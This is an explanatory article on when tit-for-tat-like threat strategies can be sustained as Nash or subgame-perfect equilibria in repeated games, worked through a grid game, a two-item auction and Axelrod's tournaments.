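# Threat strategies modelled on tit-for-tat in repeated multi-agent games, and when they can be sustained as equilibria

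## What is a threat strategy, and what would make it an equilibrium?

In game theory, a threat strategy is a plan for playing a repeated game. A player who follows one keeps to a cooperative arrangement as long as the other player does and switches to a stated punishment if the other departs from it, so the player never has to carry out the punishment if the threat works.

In a game on a small grid, two agents each have a private goal that the other can't use. A contested goal is closer to both, and either can take it. If both go to their private goals, both do well. Each would do better by taking the contested goal while the other goes to its private one, but if both try to take it, they get in each other's way. Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, built a game like this and expected a solution in which both players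 go to the side, "reserving the center square as a threat (much like tit-for-tat)". A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

Roughly, the threat is that whoever takes the contested goal in this round will face a fight for it in the next. But the fight also hurts the punisher, which could instead let the matter drop and return to the comfortable arrangement. If it would prefer that, an opponent who realises this can ignore the threat. So when is it in the punisher's own interest to carry out the threat?

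### Repeated games and stochastic games

In a simplified version of the grid, each agent chooses only whether to contest the goal or hold back from it. The payoffs are below, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B contests |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A contests** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard labels: T = 5 for taking the contested goal alone, R = 3 when both hold back, P = 1 when both contest, and S = 0 for holding back while the other takes it. Payoffs in this order make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Contesting gives a player more whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, 1 instead of 0 if the other contests), but two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

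Such a table of players, actions and payoffs describes a stage game. In a repeated game, the same players play one stage game over and over, and each play is called a round. The rules stay the same whatever the players did before. In the standard version, every player can see the history of past actions. A strategy for the repeated game assigns an action to every possible history, including histories the player never expects to see. Threats are among the actions assigned to those unexpected histories.

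Often the situation changes from one choice to the next. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the model for such cases. A stochastic game has a set of states. In each state, the players choose their actions at the same time, and their joint action determines both the rewards and the probability of moving to each possible next state. Raghavan describes it as a set of payoff tables, where the players play one table and the cell they land in determines the probability of each table coming next.

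Two flatmates who share a kitchen are playing a stochastic game. The state is whether the kitchen is clean or dirty this evening, and each flatmate decides whether to wash up. Washing up is a nuisance, but cooking in a clean kitchen is pleasant. The kitchen will be clean tomorrow if both wash up tonight, may be clean if only one does, and will be dirty if neither does. If a cleaner came every night and left the kitchen spotless, every evening would start in the same state, and the flatmates would be playing an ordinary repeated game, which is a stochastic game with one state.

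The grid game falls in between. Within a round, the state is the agents' positions, which change with every step. When the round ends, both agents return to their starting positions. Munoz de Cote and Littman call this a repeated stochastic game. After each step the round continues with probability γ, which they set at 0.95 in their grids, so a round in which nobody reached a goal would last twenty steps on average. Each round can be treated as one play of a very large stage game whose actions are complete plans for moving around the grid, so results about repeated games apply to it. They do not apply as simply to a stochastic game that never resets, because a player who punishes in that game also changes the state from which everyone continues.

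### The security value

One player can't push another's payoff below the other's security value, which is the most the punished player can guarantee itself whatever the punisher does.

In the table above, A can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by contesting, since the worst that can happen is that B contests too. Holding back guarantees A only 0. B can push A's payoff down to 1 but no lower, because A's best reply earns 1 if B contests and 5 if B holds back. Randomising does not help B. If B contests with probability q, A earns 5 − 4q by contesting, which is smallest at q = 1.

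The two calculations agree, as they always do in a two-player game where players may randomise. (Otherwise they can differ. Suppose A wins 1 when two coins match and loses 1 when they do not. If A can foresee B's choice, A wins every time, but B can hold A to an average of 0 by tossing the coin.) Munoz de Cote and Littman call the strategy behind the first calculation defensive and the one behind the second an attack strategy. The pair of security values, here (1, 1), is the disagreement point. No equilibrium can give a player less than its security value, since the player could always switch to the defensive strategy.

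### Nash equilibrium and the empty threat

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. In a single round of the game above there is only one: both contest. Repetition adds others, because a player can make its behaviour tomorrow depend on what the other does today. But the Nash test is too lenient about threats, as Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, illustrates with a stage game titled "Destroy the World":

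| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays U** | 5, 5 | 0, −10 |
| **Ann plays D** | 6, 2 | 0, −10 |

Suppose Bob plays L as long as Ann plays U, and plays R forever once she has played D. Let δ be the weight that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. Ann can keep playing U and get 5 in every round, worth 5/(1 − δ) in total, or she can play D and get 6 once and nothing afterwards. She does at least as well by playing U whenever δ is at least 1/6, which requires little patience. Bob has no reason to deviate either, since 5 is his best payoff in the table, so these strategies then form a Nash equilibrium.

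But Bob would not carry out this threat. Once Ann has played D, it requires him to take −10 in every later round, when playing L would give him at least 2. The Nash test does not detect this because it compares only what the players earn along the path they actually follow. Ann never plays D on that path, so the threat, which would hurt them both, never lowers Bob's payoff.

Subgame perfection is a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those that would never occur if the players followed the strategies. This formalises the idea that a threat must be credible, meaning that the player who makes it would want to carry it out if the occasion arose, given how play would then continue. Bob's threat fails this test, though a shorter punishment that leads back to L and U might still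 be a credible way to keep Ann at U.

### The one-shot deviation principle

A strategy must be tested after infinitely many histories, and after each one a player could deviate in any number of rounds. With discounting, it is enough to check one-shot deviations, which depart from a strategy after exactly one history and follow it everywhere else. By the one-shot deviation principle, a set of strategies is subgame-perfect if and only if no player can gain from a one-shot deviation after any history.

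One direction is immediate, because a profitable one-shot deviation is a profitable deviation. Ali proves the other direction. Suppose that some more complicated deviation gains a player ε. Payoffs within a round are bounded and later rounds count for less and less, so whatever the player does differently after some distant round accounts for less than half of ε. The player could therefore return to the original strategy at that point and still gain. Consider the last round in which this shortened plan departs from the original. If that departure is profitable by itself, it is the one-shot deviation. If it isn't, removing it doesn't lower the player's payoff, and the same reasoning applies to the previous departure. Since the plan as a whole is profitable, at least one of the departures must be profitable by itself.

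After any history in which Ann has played D, suppose Bob plays L once and then goes back to punishing. He gets at least 2 instead of −10, and nothing later changes. He gains at least 12 whatever the value of δ, so his threat fails the test however patient he is.

### Average and discounted payoffs

The proof relied on distant rounds adding little to a player's total payoff. Whether they do depends on how players add up payoffs over time, and the literature uses two main conventions for this.

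Under discounting, a stream of round payoffs u₀, u₁, u₂, … is worth (1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …). The factor 1 − δ rescales the total to a single round, so a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3. The weight δ can represent impatience or, as Ali notes, the chance that there will be another round. The other convention uses the average payoff, the long-run mean per round, which is unaffected by any finite run of losses.

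This makes a large difference for punishment. Suppose Bob softens his threat to ten rounds of R, after which he and Ann return to L and U. Under average payoffs, carrying out the punishment leaves his long-run mean at 5. Under discounting, it leaves him with about 3.6 if δ = 0.99 and about −4.8 if δ = 0.9. In the last case he would never start, because he can guarantee himself 2 by playing L.

Munoz de Cote and Littman average payoffs across rounds and apply their discount factor γ only within a round. Averaging makes threats easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that under average payoffs a player strictly prefers to deviate only if it gains in infinitely many rounds.

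The one-shot test is also unreliable when payoffs are long-run averages. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma hold back in every round, whatever has happened. A player who takes the contested goal once gains 2 in that round, but the long-run average doesn't change, so no one-shot deviation is beneficial. Yet these strategies are not even a Nash equilibrium, because a player who takes the goal in every round averages 5 instead of 3.

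Under either convention, the game must have no known last round, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. In a known last round, neither player could threaten later punishment, so both would contest. Nothing they did in the round before could then affect the last one, so they would contest there too, and so on back to the start. Fudenberg and Maskin add that experiments and anecdotes suggest people cooperate anyway when the number of rounds is large but finite. The argument is also weaker when the stage game has several equilibria, because players can choose among them at the end based on how everyone behaved earlier.

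### What the basic folk theorem promises

According to the basic folk theorem, threats can support almost any payoffs. Take any payoffs that the players can reach, if need be by alternating between outcomes, and that give each player strictly more than its security value. If the players are patient enough, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game yields those payoffs. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, all players do their part, and if one departs, the others hold that player to its security value forever. Suppose the arrangement pays a player v in every round, the most it can get in one round by departing is M, and its security value is s. Complying is at least as good as departing when v ≥ (1 − δ)M + δs, or equivalently δ ≥ (M − v)/(M − s). Because v is greater than s, the right-hand side is below 1, so any δ close enough to 1 satisfies the condition. Ann's 1/6 is this formula with M =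 6, v = 5 and s = 0.

Benoît and Krishna (1996), in a synthesis of such theorems, write that they typically leave the set of equilibrium outcomes "essentially unrestricted", so the theorems do little to predict which outcome will occur. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma A takes the contested goal in every second round, while B always holds back. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. Both figures are above 1, so the theorem covers this arrangement as well as the fair one. If the punishment is to contest forever, B will accept the arrangement once δ is above roughly 0.85, because the smaller share is still better for B than permanent conflict.

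Choosing between (3, 3) and (4, 1.5) requires a further principle. Munoz de Cote and Littman maximise the smaller of the two players' advantages over their security values. This favours the fair arrangement, (3, 3), where the smaller advantage is 2, compared with 0.5 at (4, 1.5). Others would maximise the product of the advantages. Ali thinks that having multiple equilibria is no reason to leave repetition out of the model, since real dealings do repeat and a unique prediction that ignores this deserves little trust.

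The theorem also leaves open whether the threats are credible. Fudenberg and Maskin say that the strategies in the proof are not in general subgame-perfect, because the others may have no interest in holding a deviator to its security value for ever. Bob's threat is an example, since R holds Ann to her security value of 0 and is therefore the punishment that the proof prescribes. The contested goal looks more promising, because contesting holds an opponent to 1 and is also the best reply to an opponent who contests. But that depends on P being larger than S. If fighting were worse than giving way, the punisher would be in a position closer to Bob's.

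## How does holding back from a contested goal support cooperation?

In the grid that Munoz de Cote and Littman designed to resemble the prisoner's dilemma, a player expects 46.5 from a round in which both players go for the contested goal in the centre, but loses about 2 if it lets the other take that goal unopposed. A player who expects the other to go for the centre therefore does much better by going there too. Whether the prospect of such a contest keeps a player away from the centre depends on how much the player could gain by going there and on whether the players remember the previous round.

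### The rules and the payoffs

On each turn, both players simultaneously choose to move to a neighbouring cell or stand still. Moving costs 1 and standing still is free. Players can't share a cell or pass through each other. If both try to enter the same cell, a coin flip decides who gets in, and the other stays where it was. In *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016) had people play grids with the same dynamics and specified that both players pay for the attempt. A goal is worth 100, and the round ends as soon as either player reaches one. Otherwise it continues to the next turn with probability γ = 0.95.

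The contested goal is two steps from each player, and each player's private goal is three steps away. The round ends when either player scores, so both can score only if they arrive on the same turn. If both head for their private goals, they arrive together on the third turn. If one heads for the contested goal instead, it scores on the second turn, while the other is still a step short of its private goal and ends the round with costs but no reward.

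Munoz de Cote and Littman do not list the four payoffs of this dilemma, but they follow from the rules if the step onto a goal is free:

- R = 88.3, when both go to the sides. Each pays 1 for the first step. The round reaches a second turn with probability 0.95, so the second step costs 0.95 on average. It reaches a third turn with probability 0.95² = 0.9025, which makes the goal worth 90.25. Subtracting 1.95 leaves 88.3.
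- T = 94, for going to the centre while the other goes to the side. The player pays 1 for the first step and collects 100 with probability 0.95.
- P = 46.5, when both go to the centre. They collide on the first turn, in the cell just before the goal, and both pay 1. The winner of the coin flip goes on to score and ends with 94, while the loser stands still and ends with −1. The average is 46.5.
- S = −1.95, for going to the side while the other takes the centre. The player pays for two steps and the round ends.

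The assumption that the last step carries no penalty is inferred, but it reproduces the published figures. If that step carried a penalty of 1 like the others, a player who walked to the side would get 87.4 instead of the paper's 88.3.

These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues summarise a similar grid, with goals worth 10, as a table in which T, R, P and S are 8, 7, 4 and −1.

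Fighting over the centre lowers the players' joint payoff mainly because the first score ends the round. The fights cause no injuries, and the coin flip itself has almost no effect on the payoff. Two players who fight collect one prize between them, for a joint payoff of 93, while two who go to the sides collect two, for 176.6. By comparison, a player who takes the centre from an opponent who holds back gains only 5.7, made up of 0.95 for saving one step and 4.75 for facing one less risk that the round will stop before it scores.

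Suppose A takes the centre once, and B goes for the centre in the next round. If A fights, it gets 94 and then 46.5, a total of 140.5, compared with 176.6 if it had held back. If A goes to the side instead, B takes the centre unopposed and A finishes with only 92.05. A player gets 41.8 less in a contested round than in a peaceful one, a loss about seven times as large as the gain from taking the centre.

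The threat is much weaker in the simplified table, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, than in the grid. In the table, a player gains 2 by taking the goal and loses 2 in a contested round, so one contested round only cancels the gain. If the punishment is to contest every later round, the folk theorem condition, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), requires a δ of at least 0.5 in the table but only about 0.12 in the grid.

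### What the four methods found

Munoz de Cote and Littman ran four methods on the grid. Three are forms of value iteration, which calculates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, repeating until the values settle. The three differ in how a player chooses its action in each state. The fourth, FolkEgal, is the paper's own algorithm.

| Method | How each player chooses | Payoff to each player |
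|---|---|---|
| Security-VI | As if the other were trying to make its payoff as small as possible | 46.5 |
| Friend-VI | As if the other were trying to help it | 46.0 |
| CE-VI | By a joint recommendation in each state that neither would gain by disobeying (a correlated equilibrium) | 46.5 |
| FolkEgal | By the fairest cooperative plan, with threats against anyone who departs from it | 88.8 |

Security-VI and friend-VI both send the two players to the centre, although they rest on opposite assumptions. Under security-VI, a player expects the worst and goes to the centre because giving way would leave it with nothing. A player using friend-VI goes there because the centre is closer and it assumes the other will stand aside. Their payoffs differ slightly because of what happens after a collision. Under security-VI, the loser of the coin flip stands still, since the winner will go straight to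 the goal. Under friend-VI, the loser keeps trying and is penalised for another useless step, so the average falls to (94 − 1.95)/2, or about 46.0.

The failure of CE-VI is more instructive, because the method does coordinate the players' actions and can include a recommendation that sends both to the sides. In another of the paper's grids, where the players only have to pass each other without colliding, it finds a plan that gives each player 82.8, as good as FolkEgal's. But in the prisoner's dilemma grid, the incentives within a single round would have to be enough to keep both players away from the centre, and a player who disobeys that recommendation gains 5.7 in the round.

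### Why the players need memory

All three forms of value iteration produce Markov policies, which choose actions based only on the current state. Since every round begins from the same positions, a player with a Markov policy starts every round in the same way, even if the other player took the centre in the previous round.

Suppose B always goes to the side, and let V be the present value to A of all later rounds. B will behave the same way later whatever A does now, so A compares 94 + V for taking the centre with 88.3 + V for holding back. Since V cancels, A takes the centre however patient it is and however large the stakes in later rounds are.

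If B remembers what A did, the later rounds are worth V to A if it held back and a smaller amount W if it took the centre. Taking the centre is then worth 94 + W in total and holding back is worth 88.3 + V, so holding back is better whenever V exceeds W by more than 5.7. One contested round followed by a return to peace makes V exceed W by 41.8, if A cares about the next round as much as the present one. B's memory and its willingness to act on it therefore give A a reason to stay away from the centre that A would otherwise lack.

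Without such a link between rounds, cooperation breaks down within the round. Suppose A has stepped inward and stands next to the contested goal, while B has taken its first step towards the side. A can enter now and collect 100. If it waits a turn so that B can score as well, there is a 5% chance that the round will stop, so the goal is worth only 95. A therefore enters, since doing so has no effect on later rounds. B can foresee this before its first step, and would rather contest the goal for 46.5 than walk towards one it will never reach. A can reason about B in the same way, so mutual contest is the only one of the dilemma's four combinations of routes that remains.

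*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that in repeated games, policies that ignore history form an equilibrium only if they play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every round. The passing grid has a stage-game equilibrium in which both players do well, so Markov policies can reach it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only stage-game equilibrium is mutual defection.

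Very little memory is enough to change this. Garrido-Merchán notes that a single bit can sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the grid, B could record whether A took the centre in the last round, go to the side if A did not, and go to the centre if A did. Or B could record whether A had ever taken the centre, and contest it in every round from then on. Either record has only two possible values. (They lead to very different punishments, of course.)

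Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, informally describe a Markov strategy as one that depends only on payoff-relevant past events. Who took the centre yesterday has no effect on today's starting positions, step costs or prizes. It matters today only because the players have made their behaviour depend on it, so a player who responds to it is not following a Markov strategy in this sense. A modeller can still put a record of it into the state. Garrido-Merchán describes a repeated game as a stochastic game whose state is the entire history so far, which makes every threat a rule that depends only on the current state. But requiring a policy to be Markov then no longer restricts it.

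The player who faces the threat may need memory as well. Equilibrium theory assumes that this player knows the other's strategy and can work out the consequences in advance, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to discover them. Littman and Stone, in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, paired simple learners with an opponent that punishes each departure from cooperation in the following round. In one of their games, a learner that could remember its own previous action learned to cooperate, but one without that memory did not reliably do so because it couldn't connect the punishment with what it had done one round earlier.

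### Waiting beside the contested goal

Munoz de Cote and Littman had expected the players to leave the centre empty as a threat, which would give each player 88.3. FolkEgal found a slightly better plan. One player steps inward and waits beside the contested goal while the other walks to its private goal, and both score on the third turn. They swap roles in the next round.

The player who waits loses points for one step, while the player who walks to the side loses points for two. Waiting therefore earns 90.25 − 1 = 89.25, which the paper rounds to 89.3, and walking earns 88.3 as before. Alternating gives each player an average of 88.8. This is an improvement of only about half a point per player per round, and all of it comes from the step the waiting player avoids.

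In this plan, one player scores at the contested goal in every round, so the goal no longer goes unused. The waiting player holds back from entering before its turn. This changes which player is tempted and when.

When both players are supposed to go to the sides, each can gain 5.7 by stepping inward on the first turn instead. In the waiting plan, only the player beside the goal can gain by entering early, and it can do so only on the second turn. Its step inward, which the plan requires, has already reduced its payoff by then. Entering at once would give it 94 instead of 89.25, a gain of 4.75, while the walking player would lose its 88.3 and end the round at −1.95.

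The walking player could also break the plan, by fighting for the cell beside the goal on the first turn. In this case the other player can respond within the same round, and its response determines whether the deviator gains. If the player who was meant to wait scores as soon as it wins the coin flip, the deviator can expect 46.5, as in any other fight, which is much less than the 88.3 it earns by walking. If the winner of the flip instead waits for the deviator to reach its private goal one turn late, the deviator gets 82.9 when it loses the flip and 94 when it wins. The average is about 88.4, slightly more than it earns by walking. Too much patience beside the goal would therefore give the other player a small reason to fight for the cell.

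A player cannot respond this way when the other takes the contested goal early. If both were meant to go to the sides and A steps inward instead, B sees this only after the first turn, when B has already moved in the wrong direction. A enters the goal on the second turn and the round ends. In the waiting plan B has even less warning, because B expects A's step inward and the first sign of a violation is the move that ends the round. B can respond only in the next round, after both players have returned to their starting positions, when nothing on the grid shows that A broke the plan.

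B then goes straight into the goal on what would have been its turn to wait beside it. A ends with −1.95 if it walks to the side as the rota requires, and expects 46.5 if it fights for the centre.

The waiting plan also needs memory when nobody breaks it. The players can't tell from the starting positions whose turn it is to wait, so a pair of Markov policies could not alternate. Each player would have to remember whose turn it is and whether anyone has broken the plan, which takes two bits of memory instead of one. If both could see the same coin toss before each round, they could use it to assign the roles, but the player assigned to wait would still need a reason not to enter early.

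### Two prizes instead of one

Two players can also each have their own prize and leave the other's alone. Littman and Stone illustrate this with two bidders in a daily auction for two items, each worth 4 dollars to either bidder. Bidding starts at 1 dollar and cannot exceed 3. One bidder can bid on item A alone or on both items, and the other can bid on item B alone or on both. Bidders who start on an item continue until they win it or the price reaches the limit, although Littman and Stone say that dropping this assumption would make no substantial difference.

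If only one player bids on an item, it gets the item for 1 dollar and makes a profit of 3. If both bid on it, the price rises to 3 dollars and a random draw decides who buys, so each expects a profit of half a dollar. The four payoffs follow directly:

- R = 3, when each bids on one item and wins it cheaply.
- T = 3.5, for bidding on both while the other bids on one. The player makes 3 on the uncontested item and expects 0.5 from the other.
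- P = 1, when both bid on both items and expect 0.5 from each.
- S = 0.5, for bidding on one item while the other bids on both.

This is again a prisoner's dilemma. Each player holds in reserve a bid on the item that the other normally wins. If one bids on the other's item today and the other retaliates in kind tomorrow, the first earns 3.5 and then at most 1, for a total of at most 4.5. It would have earned 6 over the two days if both had kept to their own items.

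| | Grid | Auction | Simplified table |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: contest while the other holds back | 94 | 3.5 | 5 |
| R: both hold back | 88.3 | 3 | 3 |
| P: both contest | 46.5 | 1 | 1 |
| S: hold back while the other contests | −1.95 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gain from contesting if the other holds back (T − R) | 5.7 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gain from contesting if the other contests (P − S) | 48.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Loss in a contested round compared with a peaceful one (R − P) | 41.8 | 2 | 2 |

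The threat is strong in the auction too. A bidder loses four times as much from a contested day as it gains by intruding once, compared with about seven times as much in the grid. But the two games differ in how much a player's choice depends on what it expects the other player to do.

In the auction, bidding on the other player's item raises a player's own daily profit by $0.50 and lowers the other's by $2.50, whatever the other does. A player who holds back therefore gives up $0.50 a day to spare the other a $2.50 loss. If both hold back, each earns $2 more a day than if neither did.

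In the grid the two players are after the same prize, so what a player gains by going to the centre depends on what the other does. It gains 5.7 if its opponent goes to the side and 48.45 if its opponent also goes to the centre. If a player thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will break the arrangement in this round, its expected gain from going to the centre is 0.9 × 5.7 + 0.1 × 48.45, or about 10, nearly double what it would gain if it fully trusted the other. A bidder with the same doubts would still gain only 0.5. Players in the grid may therefore break the arrangement out of fear as well as greed, even though the punishment there is larger relative to the temptation.

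The two games also differ in who loses when cooperation breaks down. When players fight over the centre of the grid, the second prize goes unclaimed and nobody benefits. In the auction, fighting over both items cuts the bidders' joint profit from 6 dollars to 2 and raises the seller's revenue from 2 dollars to 6, so the bidders' cooperation comes entirely at the seller's expense. Economists call this kind of cooperation demand reduction, and the law would treat it as collusion if the bidders openly agreed on it.

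This is why Littman and Stone speak of implicit negotiation. They argue that for a threat to work, the player making it has to convey what it will do and convince the other player that it is willing to do it, and the other player has to understand that it would be worse off if the threat were carried out. Bidders who are not allowed to talk must do all this through their bids. In Littman and Stone's daily auction, each bidder chooses its items for the day before seeing the other's choice, so it can only respond to an intrusion the next day. In real spectrum auctions, a bidder can respond sooner by immediately raising the price of licences that the intruder holds.

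## How close is this to tit-for-tat, and is tit-for-tat an equilibrium?

A bidder plays tit-for-tat if it answers an intrusion with an intrusion in the next round and returns to its own item once the other bidder does. It copies the other bidder's last move and ignores its own past moves. Ignoring its own moves is the main reason tit-for-tat is so hard to sustain as an equilibrium.

### Axelrod's tournaments

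Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Entrants submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the simplified table used here. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and Axelrod ranked them by total points. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63 programs.

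Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success in his tournaments to its being nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving and clear. Researchers later found that the result also depended on which other strategies entered and on how he scored them.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repeats, and a program by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat but can break out of long runs of retaliation. The entrants already knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. When Knight and colleagues added the old programs to a modern collection, making a field of 272, Borufsen's ranked highest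 of the originals, in 16th place. Tit-for-tat never came first in the 50,000 repeats of a 176-strategy tournament reported in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

Tit-for-tat's success also depended on how the tournament was scored. Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, took the scores from the first tournament and regrouped the programs into three preliminary groups of five, with a final between the group winners. Over all 756,756 possible groupings, tit-for-tat won 11% of the finals and another program won 30%. If the score had been the number of opponents beaten, tit-for-tat would have come last, because it can't outscore its opponent in a match. It contests only after the other player has contested, so it never takes the prize unopposed more often than its opponent does.

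Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium if a player who faces it can't gain by playing something other than tit-for-tat. Tournament results don't settle this, because they only measure how a program does against the other programs that entered.

### What the reserved goal has in common with tit-for-tat

Munoz de Cote and Littman liken the strategy to tit-for-tat, and the resemblance is clear. Each player leaves the contested goal alone at first. If one takes it, the other goes for it in the next round, and if the offender returns to its private goal, the other returns to its own.

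But two tit-for-tat players would not have the threatened fight. Suppose A takes the goal while B holds back. In the next round B copies A and goes for the centre, while A copies B and walks to the side, so B takes the goal unopposed. In the round after that they swap again. A's punishment is to get S, which is −1.95 in the grid, rather than the 46.5 it could expect from a fight. They fight only if A refuses to accept this punishment. If both do go for the centre, two tit-for-tat players will keep fighting over it in every later round because each copies the other, whereas the threat is of one contested round followed by peace.

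Copying also has no clear meaning when a round has several steps. If the players start on opposite sides of the goal, a step east takes one of them towards it and the other away from it, so a player can't just repeat the other's moves. It first has to classify them as holding back or contesting, and the classification depends on the plan. In the plan where one player waits beside the goal, the rota requires a first step inward from one player and forbids it to the other. If the round stops by chance after the first turn, B also can't tell whether A was going to wait or enter early.

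In the rest of this section, a player's whole route counts as one move. Going to the side counts as holding back, and going to the centre counts as contesting.

### Godfather: a threat that need not copy

Littman and Stone proposed a more general rule that doesn't require copying the other player. They named it Godfather because it makes the other player an offer it can't refuse. A Godfather player first looks for a targetable pair, which is one action for each player that together give both more than their security values. It plays its half of the pair in the first round and after any round in which the other player played the other half. Otherwise, it holds the other player to its security value in the next round.

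In the prisoner's dilemma this is exactly tit-for-tat, because the targetable pair is for both players to hold back, and contesting holds the opponent to its security value. In other games the punishment may be very different from the offence. Stone and Littman give the following example in *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, with the Godfather player choosing the row and its payoffs listed first. The action names are added here.

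| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 4 | 2, 1 | 6, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 1 | 2, 5 | 9, 2 |

The security values are 2 for the row player and about 2.7 for the column player. Top and Right give them 6 and 3, so this pair of actions is the offer. If the column player departs from it, the row player must choose at random in the next round, playing Top with probability 4/7 and Bottom with probability 3/7, since any other mixture would let the column player earn more than its security value. The row player cannot copy the column player's move, as in tit-for-tat, because the column player has three actions and the row player has two.

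These payoffs also show a weakness in the rule. Suppose the column player plays Left and gets 4 instead of 3. In the next round, while the row player is randomising, the column player returns to Right and gets about 2.6 on average. It has now played its half of the pair, so Godfather forgives it and it can play Left again. By alternating, it averages about 3.3, more than the 3 it was offered. The threat holds it to its security value during punishment, but one round of punishment doesn't cancel the gain from the round before. A patient player would accept the offer if the punishment lasted at least four rounds, whatever it played during them.

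The same thing would happen in a prisoner's dilemma if players scored more by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating. Many writers, including Knight and colleagues, rule this out by adding the condition 2R > T + S to the definition of the game. All three games in the previous section satisfy it.

Godfather can also lower the payoff of the player who uses it. In Littman and Stone's version of chicken (T = 3.5, R = 3, S = 1.5, P = 1), the worst outcome for each player is that both contest. If the other player keeps contesting, a Godfather player does the same and earns 1 per round, although it could get 1.5 by giving way. Littman and Stone acknowledge that Godfather's punishment is not always the best response to a defection.

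### Does tit-for-tat pass the Nash test?

Suppose B plays tit-for-tat and A is looking for the best reply. B's next move depends only on A's last one, so A needs to consider only three plans: never take the goal, take it in every round, or alternate between taking it and holding back. (A plan that mixes these can't beat the best of them.)

If A takes the goal in every round, B contests from the second round on, just as it would under a threat to contest forever. The folk theorem condition therefore applies again, and never taking the goal is at least as good if

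δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If A alternates, it gets T, S, T, S and so on, worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²), compared with R/(1 − δ) for holding back every time. Holding back is at least as good if R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least both fractions. With Axelrod's payoffs, the fractions are 1/2 and 2/3, so a player who cares two thirds as much about the next round as about this one has no reason to deviate. Axelrod told entrants in his second tournament that each move had a 0.346% chance of being the last, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.997, well above both fractions.

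Alternating is more tempting here than contesting in every round because tit-for-tat forgives so quickly. A player who always contests ends up with a long series of 1s, while one who alternates takes a single 0 each time and can then collect another 5.

### The four conditions for subgame perfection

Now suppose that a player has departed from the plan. Tit-for-tat depends only on the previous round, so there are four kinds of history to check: both players held back in the last round, only A contested, only B contested, or both contested. The one-shot deviation principle allows each to be tested separately, with B following tit-for-tat throughout and A either following it or departing from it once and then returning to it.

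| Last round | What A should do now | A's payoffs if it obeys | A's payoffs if it departs once | A obeys if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both held back | Hold back | R, R, R, … | T, S, T, … | δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) |
| Only B contested | Contest | T, S, T, … | R, R, R, … | δ ≤ (T − R)/(R − S) |
| Only A contested | Hold back | S, T, S, … | P, P, P, … | δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P) |
| Both contested | Contest | P, P, P, … | S, T, S, … | δ ≤ (P − S)/(T − P) |

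The top two rows compare the same two streams of payoffs in opposite directions. If A cares enough about the future to leave the goal alone, it also cares enough to let B off after B has taken it, since B is about to hold back anyway and peace would return at once. Only a player who is exactly indifferent will both hold back and punish. The bottom two rows clash in the same way. All four conditions can therefore hold together only if

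δ = (T − R)/(R − S) = (P − S)/(T − P).

Magazinnik, in *Repeated Games*, checks the two histories at the top of the table and concludes that tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect only under a "knife-edge condition", δ = (T − R)/(R − S). With Axelrod's payoffs, that condition requires δ = 2/3, but the other two histories require δ = 1/4, so no value of δ satisfies all four. If δ is 2/3, for instance, two players who have just fought must keep fighting under tit-for-tat, for 1 each per round, but either would gain by holding back once and starting the alternation of 0 and 5.

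Let x be what a player gains by contesting when the other holds back (T − R), y what it gains by contesting when the other also contests (P − S), and m how much more a player gets from peace than from a fight (R − P). The two fractions are x/(y + m) and y/(x + m), which are equal when x(x + m) = y(y + m). Since x, y and m are all positive, this requires x = y. So tit-for-tat can pass the test only in a game where contesting gains a player exactly as much against an opponent who contests as against one who holds back, and even then only at one value of δ.

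### The auction, the grid and the simplified table

The figures below are arithmetic on the payoffs of the three games and do not come from a published analysis.

| | Grid | Auction | Simplified table |
|---|---|---|---|
| (T − R)/(T − P) | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| (T − R)/(R − S) | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| (P − S)/(T − P) | 1.02 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium if δ is | at least 0.12 | at least 0.2 | at least 0.67 |
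| Tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect if δ is | no value | exactly 0.2 | no value |

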